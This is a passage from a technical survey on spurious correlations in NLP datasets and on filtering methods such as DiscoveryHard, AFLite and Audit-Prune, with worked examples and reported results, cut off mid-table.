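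Gardner and colleagues themselves make an exception in one analysis, of which word a prepositional phrase attaches to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase attaches to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it attaches to the noun. Some combinations of verb and preposition nearly determine the answer. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to "have". They don't count this as an artifact, because it is how English works. That seems right, but the judgement comes from knowing English, since the conditional probability would look the same if the pattern were an accident of sampling.

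### Pizza, sushi and what causes the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, turns this point into a general argument, using a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the two are associated.

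| Food | Sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pizza | positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| sushi | negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| pizza | negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |
| sushi | positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |

If the finished sentences always match these choices, then

*P*(positive | pizza) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

So a classifier given only the word "pizza" can predict "positive" and be right four times in five. But the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective, so changing only "pizza" to "sushi" leaves the label the same. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance. The correlation between "pizza" and positive sentiment comes from the reviewers' tastes. Among reviewers with α = −0.6, the same calculation gives 0.2, so predicting "positive" from "pizza" is right only one time in five.

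"Delicious" is different because replacing it with "disappointing" does reverse the sentiment. Suppose that it occurs four times as often in positive sentences as in negative ones, where it needs a negation ("wasn't delicious"). If the two sentiments are equally common, *P*(positive | delicious) is also 0.8, so a classifier over single words treats the two cues alike. This correlation would disappear only if people negated the word much more often or if its meaning changed. Eisenstein argues that how often people combine particular things varies a lot between sources of text, while basic facts about what words mean are fairly stable.

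The toy grammar also produces the reverse case, a word that matters but has no correlation with the label. Suppose half of the positive sentences are of the type "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then occurs equally often with both labels, and so does "wasn't". A shallow classifier can't predict the label from either word alone, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. A low shallow score therefore doesn't show that a word is irrelevant to the task.

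Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between feature and label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. He also shows that correlations rarely vanish altogether. Even this tiny grammar meets Gardner and colleagues' requirement only if foods and sentiments are unrelated and negation is perfectly balanced in both positive and negative sentences. If people negate less than half the time, a correlation appears even though no one has been biased in any ordinary sense. A larger grammar must meet more such conditions.

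Mined pairs also complicate the causal test, because the writer of a pair chose the marker and the sentences together. In Eisenstein's model the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and rates it, but he notes that the label can cause the text when a writer has the label in mind first. For a mined pair, asking whether a cue causes the marker means asking which marker the writer would have chosen if the sentence had been different. We can't tell this from fastText's accuracy, but someone who knows the language often can.

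### Necessary and sufficient cues

Causal tests don't always give a plain yes or no. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare two cues that researchers had called spurious. One is a director's name in a film review. If reviewers like Spielberg, his name predicts praise, but replacing it leaves the opinion unchanged. The other is "not" in natural language inference. In their example, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, which nobody could determine without knowing whether the hypothesis contains "not".

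To express the difference, they adapt two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature *x* and a label *y* in a given context:

- The probability of necessity applies to an example that has *x* and the label *y*. It is the probability that the label would change if someone replaced *x* with something else that fits.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to an example that has neither *x* nor the label *y*. It is the probability that the label would become *y* if someone put *x* in.

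Necessity and sufficiency are then averaged over contexts. The director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity, because removing it usually changes the answer, but low on sufficiency, because adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. "The movie is brilliant" is nearly sufficient for a positive label, since adding it to most reviews would make them more favourable.

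Joshi and colleagues show how one might estimate necessity for another cue in natural language inference, word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". They replace one word of the hypothesis at a time. Three of the four replacements, "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" and "The actor paid the guard", change the label to neutral, while "An actor paid the doctor" is still entailed. The probability of necessity is therefore 0.75 on this tiny sample. Sufficiency is lower, because many hypotheses reuse the premise's words without following from it.

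They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. This makes almost everything in language at least slightly spurious, because some context can nearly always override a word, and they admit that the definition may be too strict. The distinction between the two kinds of spurious cue is more useful. A model should ignore the director's name. It should depend on "not", and it goes wrong only when it depends on "not" and neglects the rest of the sentence. (Joshi and colleagues also found that methods for removing a model's biases work differently on the two kinds.)

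We can't distinguish these cases by shallow predictability either. It does show that a word is informative on its own in this dataset, which is a reason to check whether a trained model relies on that word alone.

### Why complete balance is the wrong target

Suppose a dataset builder decides to be safe and remove every correlation a model could exploit. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this can't succeed and that it would do harm if it did. Their first example is a training set of four phrases:

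| Text | Label |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, and Gardner and colleagues' condition holds. But a model can still memorise the word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong, and it can only guess the label of "good" on its own.

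Balancing word pairs as well, by adding a second copy of each phrase with the opposite label, would leave nothing in the data that predicts the label. Longer texts allow intermediate amounts of balancing, but a dataset balanced for every combination of features up to the length of its longest text still contains no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones, and whether any algorithm could find it.

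Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that training data should be balanced to remove such associations. Writers leave out most of the context, so readers constantly rely on default assumptions. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift. Exceptions are easy to imagine, but a reader who didn't make this assumption would misunderstand many stories. Balancing the data until gifts are no longer associated with happiness would remove common sense along with the shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to the training data, so that models learn when a default doesn't apply. They also want models to be able to decline to answer when there is too little context.

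They make an exception for social stereotypes, where a model should often have no default, and they accept that balancing and filtering can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They object to treating the removal of all easy correlations as the goal. The objection applies with some force to discourse markers. The default meaning of "unfortunately" is that bad news follows, and a filter that deleted every pair in which this was obvious would keep mainly the unusual cases.

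### Pipelines that keep the predictable pairs

Builders of text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and similar uses, also train on mined pairs. But many treat predictability as a sign of quality and delete the pairs that a model fails to predict.

An influential example is E5, a family of models from Microsoft. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.3 billion pairs of texts from the web, such as a Reddit post with a comment on it, or a question with an upvoted answer. The model has to learn which second text belongs with which first text, with no marker as a label. Many pairs are poor, because people often reply with jokes or go off topic.

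To clean the data, Wang and colleagues trained a first model on all the pairs, then used it to rank each pair's true second text against a million random ones. They kept a pair only if the true text ranked in the top two, which left about 270 million pairs, or roughly a fifth. They call this a consistency-based filter because the model's prediction must agree with the label. It relies on the observation that neural networks trained on noisy data tend to learn the clean labels first and only later memorise the wrong ones.

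With a million training pairs, filtering raised the average score on six search tasks from 34.9 to 40.7 out of 100. With all the available pairs, it raised the score from 50.0 to 51.6, even though the unfiltered set was more than four times as large.

Other papers have adopted the method. *Nomic Embed* (2024) ranked the pairs with a separate, existing embedding model and kept about 235 million. It also reports that using a fixed similarity threshold instead of a ranking threw out good pairs whose texts had low similarity. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) extended the top-two rule to many languages and kept 1.6 billion pairs. *MOSAIC* (2025) applies a similar filter when adapting a model to a specialised field.

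Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026), in *StaRSE*, come closest to reversing Sileo and colleagues' procedure. They mined adjacent sentences from Russian web text and kept only pairs with a word overlap of at least 0.20, measured as twice the number of shared content words divided by the total number of content words in both sentences. For example, two sentences with six and four content words pass if they share one. A model trained with these pairs scored 49.9 on a broad Russian benchmark, compared with 48.2 for one trained with unfiltered adjacent sentences. Each score comes from a single run, and the mixture of sources also differed, so the filter may not have caused the improvement.

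Two other recent papers suggest a similar conclusion. For the Google model described in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) dropped its predecessor's practice of giving extra weight to harder training examples, partly because this amplified noisy and weakly associated pairs. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) uses language models to judge the training data directly, for instance to find texts wrongly treated as non-matches.

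Sileo and colleagues used held-out predictions to delete pairs that the classifier got right, whereas a method called confident learning uses such predictions to delete examples whose labels they contradict, on the theory that those labels are wrong. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested confident learning on Russian datasets. On TERRa, an entailment dataset, the method removed more than a third of the training examples and still improved the resulting model. This result would be surprising if the unpredictable examples were the most valuable.

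Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) give direct evidence in *Dataset Cartography* that unpredictable examples are often mislabelled. They trained RoBERTa-large for several passes over a dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each example's official label after every pass. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence in the example, and their standard deviation is the variability. When both are low, the model gets the example wrong throughout training.

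To test whether wrong labels lead to low model confidence, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the examples in WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank questions about common sense, choosing examples that were easy for the model. After retraining, the model's confidence in the flipped examples fell sharply, and a simple classifier could recognise them from confidence alone. The researchers then ran this classifier on the original data and re-annotated a sample without looking at the official labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of those it did not flag. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) similarly finds that such examples contain the least information a model can use.

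This doesn't refute the case for deleting easy pairs, because the two practices measure different things. An embedding model compares the two texts of a pair, so a high rank means they fit together. fastText succeeds on a Discovery pair when the words in the separate sentences indicate the marker, whether or not the sentences fit together. RoBERTa-large is also far more capable than fastText, which averages word vectors. An example is suspicious if RoBERTa-large still gets it wrong after several passes, but fastText may fail on an example just because it requires reading both sentences.

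The benchmarks also differ. Search tasks reward a model for recognising that two texts share a subject, which is what a consistency filter selects for. Malashenko and colleagues' encoder averages word vectors, much like fastText. It beats earlier encoders of its type on most kinds of task, but on entailment it only roughly matches them, scoring 52.5 against 79.6 for the best transformer in the comparison. Malashenko and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which is poorly suited to relations between sentences.

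Anyone who deletes predictable mined pairs should still expect to concentrate some of the noise. Suppose 10% of a marker's pairs have essentially random labels, which a classifier almost never guesses. If it guesses 24% of the good pairs and someone deletes those, the share of random labels rises from 10% to about 13%. If it guesses 80%, the share rises to about 36%. The filter does remove another type of bad label, found on junk like "Very, very cold.", because fastText predicts it easily.

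### Four cues compared

When the cue is "very" in the remaining sentence, fastText's 90.7% does indicate a problem, but the cue isn't quite spurious in the usual sense. In "Very, very cold." the second "very" is tied to the first, and the label would have been different if the writer had repeated a different word, so the cue passes the test of necessity. The problem is the label, which doesn't represent any relation between sentences, and analyzing the cue alone wouldn't reveal that. Deleting these pairs loses nothing.

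When one sentence has "secondly" and the next has "thirdly", both the marker and the relation are real. If the first sentence had said "firstly", the writer would have continued with "secondly", so the cue is necessary in Joshi and colleagues' sense and often nearly sufficient. A human reader would use it without feeling that it was cheating. fastText's success shows that a model can get the pair right without representing either of the numbered points. Someone who wants sentence vectors that capture meaning still has a reason to delete the pair, because a model would learn little from it.

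In natural language inference datasets, "not" in the hypothesis predicts the label "contradiction" for two reasons. Negation can turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction, and crowd workers found it a quick way to write one. A shallow classifier measures the combined effect, so finding out whether a model overuses the word requires testing the model itself. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) tested a RoBERTa model trained for inference. On MultiNLI, when the hypothesis contained "not" and the model answered "contradiction", it was right 94.5% of the time. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, the model still answered "contradiction" for 55% of the examples with "not" in the hypothesis. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55.6 points lower on those examples than on ANLI as a whole. The model needs the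 word but relies on it too much. Deleting every example in which "not" predicts the label would also delete much of the evidence about what negation does.

**First-person words with "personally".** "Personally, I prefer tea" is ordinary English, but "Personally, the committee prefers tea" is odd. A first-person word is therefore close to necessary for "personally", though far from sufficient, since most sentences with "I" don't open with "personally". The search pattern didn't create this cue. The cue does lie within one sentence, so a model that uses it learns nothing about how two sentences relate. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the vectors are for. A first-person word is useful evidence for separating opinions from facts, which is one of the tasks on which Sileo and colleagues tested their model.

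## How filters find and remove the examples a shallow classifier solves

A filter can't tell these four cues apart. It works from a classifier's predictions, and a correct prediction looks the same whether it came from a leftover "very" or from the meaning of "personally". Most filters follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Choose the features that will describe each example, such as its words or a vector from a pretrained model.
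2. Train a classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest, until every example has at least one held-out prediction.
3. Turn the predictions into a score for each example.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. Stop, or go back to step 2 with the examples that remain.

The predictions must be held-out because a classifier with enough features can fit its training examples whatever their labels are. fastText, for instance, can give every three-word sequence its own vector, and many sentences contain a sequence that occurs nowhere else in the data. With enough training, the classifier could memorise the labels of these sentences by tying each label to such a sequence, and a filter based on its predictions would then delete the sentences because they had been memorised. A held-out prediction can be right only by luck or because the example shares a pattern, such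 as a cue, with other examples.

Step 5 matters because deleting examples can make a cue predict the opposite label. Suppose a word occurs in 600 positive reviews and 400 negative ones, and the classifier uses nothing else. It predicts "positive" every time and is right 600 times. Deleting all 600 leaves only negative reviews, so the word now predicts the label perfectly. If the filter instead deletes 200 positive reviews and then retrains the classifier, 400 of each label remain and the word no longer helps predict the label. This also keeps 800 reviews instead of 400. The reversal is much weaker with hundreds of labels, because ruling out one label hardly narrows down the rest.

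### DiscoveryHard

Sileo and colleagues built their filtered dataset, DiscoveryHard, from the five-part fastText predictions described earlier. Each classifier passed over its training data only once.

For each pair, fastText ranks all 243 candidate markers, and the rule deletes the pair if the true marker is in the top five. This catches more pairs than deleting only the correct guesses would, including those whose marker fastText ranked just behind a near-synonym, as it may have done with "frequently" and "often". A marker placed at random would be in the top five only about 2% of the time, so the rule deletes few pairs by chance. Sileo and colleagues don't report how many pairs the rule removed, but it must be at least about a fifth, because fastText guessed the marker correctly for that share.

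They then dropped every candidate marker with fewer than 10,000 surviving pairs, which left 174 markers. They sampled exactly 10,000 pairs for each, or 1.74 million in all.

The procedure therefore deletes both examples and labels. Deleting an example leaves the marker in the dataset with its harder pairs, but dropping a label removes all of that candidate's pairs, including those fastText couldn't predict. Dropping labels suits candidates like "very", which don't belong in the task, but the 10,000-pair minimum is a crude way to find them because it can remove a rare but genuine marker and keep a common candidate that doesn't belong. A candidate that starts with the maximum of 200,000 pairs is dropped only if fastText ranks it in the top five for more than 95% of them, while one that starts with 12,000 is dropped if the figure is about 17%.

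For comparison, Sileo and colleagues made an unfiltered dataset, DiscoveryBase, with the same 174 markers and the same number of pairs per marker. A difference between models trained on the two datasets must therefore come from deleting individual pairs or from chance. The comparison can't show whether dropping the other 69 candidate markers helped, since both datasets lack them.

### AFLite: repeated filtering with many classifiers

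Sileo and colleagues filtered once, using one prediction for each pair. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) makes many predictions for each example and repeats the process. It first appeared in *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

Earlier adversarial filtering, used for the multiple-choice datasets SWAG and HellaSwag, replaced wrong answers that a model rejected too easily with new machine-written ones. This method needs a way to generate replacements and must retrain the model in every round. AFLite only deletes examples, so it works on any labelled dataset. It also takes little compute, because a large model converts each example into a vector once, and AFLite repeatedly trains only linear classifiers on those vectors.

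Le Bras and colleagues describe the goal that AFLite approximates. For a subset *S* of the data, take a random part of *S* as a training set, fit a linear classifier to it, and measure the classifier's accuracy on the rest of *S*. Let *R*(*S*) be the average accuracy over all such splits. The ideal filter would find

the subset *S* with the lowest *R*(*S*), among all subsets with at least *n* examples.

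The minimum size *n* prevents the filter from deleting almost everything. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real dataset, because even with 100 examples there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 of them, and each choice would need its own set of classifiers.

The average can, however, be rewritten as a sum over examples. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability that a classifier trained without example *i* predicts its label correctly. If all the splits have the same size and are equally likely, every example is held out equally often, so

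*R*(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ *p*(*i*),

where the sum runs over the examples in *S*. This suggests deleting the examples with the highest *p*(*i*). The shortcut is imperfect, because deleting one example changes the training sets and therefore the scores of the others. Le Bras and colleagues note that a better search would look ahead to those changes, but they found the cheaper method good enough.

For SNLI, the steps were as follows:

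1. Train RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data and set that 10% aside. Use the trained model to turn every remaining premise and hypothesis into a single vector, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Draw 50,000 examples at random, fit a linear classifier to their vectors, and predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
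4. Delete the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75, or until the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

This invented case shows one round. The filter has 20 held-out predictions for each of five examples and may delete at most two examples per round.

| Example | Correct predictions | Score | Result |
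| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | deleted |
| B | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | deleted |
| C | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | kept for now |
| D | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | kept |
| E | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | kept |

The average score, which estimates *R*(*S*), is 0.67 before the deletion. C's score is above the threshold, but C stays because the filter deletes at most two examples per round. In the next round, the filter trains new classifiers without A and B. If C was easy only because it shared a cue with them, its score might fall to 0.60. No example would then reach 0.75, and the filter would stop with C still in the dataset. Deleting everything above 0.75 in the first round would have removed C unnecessarily.

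Le Bras and colleagues tested whether AFLite removes cues by planting some in synthetic data. They generated points in two concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and labeled each point by its ring. They then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the label. On the most widely separated rings, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% afterwards, which is close to guessing. A classifier that can learn curved boundaries dropped only from 97.0% to 90.7%. On the closest rings, it dropped from 83.8% to 70.7%, so the filtered data was harder for this classifier too.

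The results on SNLI depend heavily on which model supplies the vectors. In the table below, ESIM is an older natural language inference network that uses fixed word vectors. The RoBERTa column gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large trained and tested on each version of the dataset.

| Source of the vectors | Training examples | RoBERTa | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filtering | 550,000 | 92.6% | 88.1% |
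| ESIM | 138,000 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 examples chosen at random.

Le Bras and colleagues also tested whether the repetition is worthwhile. They used a single model to delete the most predictable examples in one pass, leaving a dataset of the same size. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on it, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure, so the full procedure removes about ten points' worth of predictability that a single pass misses. But the experiment replaced both 64 classifiers with one and many rounds with one, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that the filter removed more cues, because wrong labels lower the score too.

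Some of the drop seems to come from worse examples, since people's scores also fell by ten points on the data filtered with RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may delete examples that are just easy. One deleted pair has the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". The answer, entailment, is easy to guess from the shared words, but it is also plainly correct. AFLite kept a pair with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", which is labeled "neutral" although many readers would call it entailment.

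### AFLite on WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite for questions modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. A typical problem is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two versions are called twins. Because twins share almost every word but have opposite answers, word counts should be of little use for predicting the answer.

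Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, each with a blank in place of the pronoun. Other workers checked them, and about 53,000 passed. The checkers rejected questions that a person could answer from the words around the blank alone, but nobody reading one question at a time can notice a pattern that runs through thousands. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those questions. They ran AFLite on the remaining 47,000. In each round, they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and deleted at most 500 questions. About 12,300 questions survived.

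One pattern in the deleted questions involved positive and negative words. In one pair of twins, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can match the positive adjective to the thing the monkey loves and the negative one to the thing he ignores. No single word reveals the answer, so a filter based on word counts would miss the pattern. The pattern is less obviously spurious, since a person would probably reason in much the same way. A pair that the filter kept asks which of two boys had less time to get ready for school, given when each woke up. The question doesn't describe either boy in positive or negative terms, so answering it requires some reasoning about time.

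Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter that used only words. It summed each word's association with the answer "option 1" and kept twins whose totals were similar. They then reduced each question's vector to one number and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much those numbers' distributions differed between the two possible answers. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after deleting questions at random, 2.42 after the word filter and 0.12 after AFLite. The measure is biased towards AFLite, which chose its deletions using the same vectors, but the drop is strong evidence that AFLite did what it was designed to do to them.

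The later rounds probably also deleted some questions by chance. Each classifier trains on 10,000 questions however many remain. When 47,000 remain, each question is held out from about 50 of the 64 classifiers, but when only 12,500 remain, it is held out from about 12. If classifiers guess at random, a question gets at least 9 correct predictions out of 12 about 7% of the time. The actual rate is likely higher, because by then the classifiers share most of their training data and tend to get the same questions right by chance.

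### Audit-Prune: six named features

AFLite's vectors consist of hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning, so the filter doesn't show which cue made an example predictable. Namjoo and colleagues took the opposite approach with Audit-Prune, which they applied to TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its newer version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer.

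The method describes an answer by six features:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negations it contains
- how often it uses hedges such as "usually" or "might"
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- its type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number

These features have almost nothing to do with whether an answer is true, but a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) used them to label held-out answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715, without access to the questions. Both answers to a question always stayed in the same part of the data, so the classifier never trained on one answer and predicted the other.

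Most of the signal comes from negation. Namjoo and colleagues report that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC drops to 0.592. This cue, too, is hard to call simply spurious, because a question about a superstition often has "nothing happens" as its correct answer. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation can be appropriate in a test about misconceptions, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through style.

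Audit-Prune deletes whole pairs, each consisting of the true and the false answer to one question. For each feature *f*, let *d*ᵢ(*f*) be the value for the true answer in pair *i* minus the value for the false one, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Let *D*(*f*) be the average of these gaps over the dataset, and *β*(*f*) the weight that the logistic regression gives the feature. The score of a pair is

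*b*ᵢ = Σ |*β*(*f*)| · |*d*ᵢ(*f*)|,

where the sum includes only the features for which *d*ᵢ(*f*) and *D*(*f*) have the same sign. A pair gets a high score if its two answers differ in the same direction as the dataset as a whole, on features that the classifier relies on.

Here is an invented case with three of the features:

| Feature | Weight, ignoring sign | Average gap | Gap in pair 1 | Adds to score | Gap in pair 2 | Adds to score |
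| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of negations | 0.8 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 1.20 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Number of words | 0.3 | +0.2 | −1.0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.12 |
| Average word length | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.05 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.25 | | 0.12 |

In pair 1, the true answer has more negations than the false one, as is typical of the dataset, so the filter removes this pair first. In pair 2, the false answer has more negations. This pair helps balance the dataset, and the filter keeps it because its score is low.

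The algorithm deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates all the scores and repeats. It measures the held-out AUC after each deletion and stops deleting once the AUC is at or below a chosen target. It then goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the target, since a pair that looked harmful early on may be harmless once others are gone.

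With a target AUC of 0.53, the algorithm deleted 403 of the 790 pairs and restored 89. The final dataset has 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. That figure somewhat understates how predictable the pairs are, because the algorithm used the same AUC to decide which pairs to keep.

Refitting made a large difference here too. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they deleted. This is probably in part because deleting pairs to correct the original imbalance eventually creates the opposite one, as described earlier.

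The search still deletes more pairs than necessary. With a target of 0.56 it kept 536 pairs, but with the looser target of 0.57 it kept only 497. Those 536 pairs also meet the looser target, so the run at 0.57 deleted at least 39 pairs unnecessarily.

### How the choices affect what remains

| | DiscoveryHard | AFLite on SNLI | Audit-Prune on TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | words and short phrases | RoBERTa vectors | six features of style |
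| Part of the input used | sentences, without interaction | premise and hypothesis together | answers only |
| Rule for deletion | true marker in the top five | score of at least 0.75 | highest *b*ᵢ, until the AUC reaches 0.53 |
| Rounds | one | many | many, then restoring pairs |
| Examples left | 1.74 million of 19 million, partly through sampling | 92,000 of 550,000 | 476 of 790 |

What a correct prediction shows depends on the features the classifier uses. fastText is additive, so it can't solve a pair by relating its two sentences. AFLite's final classifier is also linear, but on SNLI its inputs are vectors that RoBERTa, after training on the task, computed from the premise and hypothesis together. Those vectors may already contain the result of comparing the sentences. A high score therefore shows that the example is easy for RoBERTa, whether RoBERTa used a shortcut or compared the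 sentences' meanings. This makes AFLite a poor guide to which cues are shallow, and may explain why the filtered data became harder for people too.

Giving the classifier only part of the input reduces this problem, because a classifier that isn't given the question can't work the answer out from it. It may still have learned the fact beforehand, which is a risk with large language models but hardly with a classifier that uses six features of style. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine AFLite's loop with a partial-input classifier in a method called Iterative Bias Pruning, and apply it to questions about images and video. But such a filter misses any cue that involves the part left out.

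Named features let a person decide whether a cue is spurious before deleting anything, and they don't require a classifier. In *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, a study of how models work out the order of events in a text, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) count how often each pattern occurs with each label. In one dataset, verbs ending in "-ing" described a future event in 13% of cases. An example counts as going against the cue if its label is much rarer with that pattern than in the data overall. The method is easy to inspect, but it finds only the patterns that someone thought to count.

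Namjoo and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature directly by running AFLite on TruthfulQA's answers, using vectors from an existing embedding model. With 476 pairs left, the six features still gave an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune and 0.715 for a random selection. AFLite had thus removed part of a cue without anyone specifying that cue. The comparison favours Audit-Prune, which deletes pairs specifically to lower this AUC.

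Filters that use opaque features also miss some shortcuts, because a filter removes only what its own model can exploit. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 16 points higher on data filtered with ESIM than on data filtered with RoBERTa's own vectors. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 could answer 51.5% of a set of legal questions from the options alone, even though the questions had passed a filter based on another model.

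The thresholds also reflect different aims. DiscoveryHard and AFLite score each example separately, so if a cue makes nearly every example containing it predictable, they remove nearly all of those examples, at least in a single pass. Audit-Prune sets a limit for the dataset as a whole. It can keep a true answer that begins with "No" as long as enough false answers also do, which preserves more of a cue's ordinary uses. This approach is easiest when every example has a natural partner with the opposite label, which mined discourse-marker pairs don't have.

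Filtering also changes the mix of examples, even if no one intends it to. AFLite left SNLI with many more neutral examples than contradictions, and about a third of the surviving WinoGrande questions had lost their twins, which weakens the balance they were meant to provide. Sileo and colleagues avoided a shift in labels by sampling the same number of pairs for every marker. Audit-Prune keeps one true and one false answer per question, but the mix of topics still shifted. Only 1 of the 10 pairs about politics and 6 of the 22 about superstitions survived, compared with 78 of the 100 in the general category of misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues describe the deletions as broad because all 37 categories kept at least one pair.

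## What filtering discourse-marker pairs did to sentence representations

Sileo and colleagues removed the pairs whose marker fastText could easily predict, hoping that the harder pairs would push the encoder towards higher-level reasoning. Since fastText can often find the marker by adding up words, an encoder trained on the easy pairs might also learn to choose markers without representing a sentence's full meaning, which Nie and colleagues had argued the task requires. Comparing DiscoveryHard with DiscoveryBase, an unfiltered dataset of equal size, directly tests whether the filtering helped.

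Another version, DiscoveryShuffled, is DiscoveryBase with the second sentences shuffled among pairs with the same marker, as in the earlier fastText test.

### Training and testing the encoders

The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each word. For each of the 4,096 positions in these vectors, it keeps the largest value across all the words. Its inputs are GloVe word vectors, which other researchers computed from a huge web corpus and which stay fixed during training.

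If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the vectors of the two sentences, the marker classifier receives

[*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₁ ⊙ *h*₂, |*h*₂ − *h*₁|],

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. For the toy vectors (2, −1) and (3, 1), the products are (6, −1) and the absolute differences are (1, 2). A linear classifier that received only *h*₁ and *h*₂ would be additive. The products and differences let it respond to how the sentences compare. The encoder itself never reads the two sentences together.

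Sileo and colleagues then tested each frozen encoder on nine transfer tasks from *SentEval*, a toolkit by Conneau and Kiela (2018) that trains a simple classifier on the sentence vectors for each task. For tasks on sentence pairs, the new classifier receives the same four-part combination and learns from scratch how to use it.

Another test used implicit discourse relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), where annotators labeled the relation between two pieces of text that no marker connects. The test has a coarse version with 5 classes and a fine version with 16.

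The remaining tests were linguistic probes, which check whether a simple classifier can predict a basic property of a sentence from its vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten of them in *What you can cram into a single vector*, and Sileo and colleagues report nine. In one, the classifier predicts the tense of the main verb, and in another it detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped.

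### The results

| Transfer task | What the classifier has to decide | Base | Hard | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | whether a film review is favourable | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| CR | whether a product review is favourable | 86.3 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| SUBJ | whether a sentence is subjective | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MPQA | whether a phrase expresses a positive opinion | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
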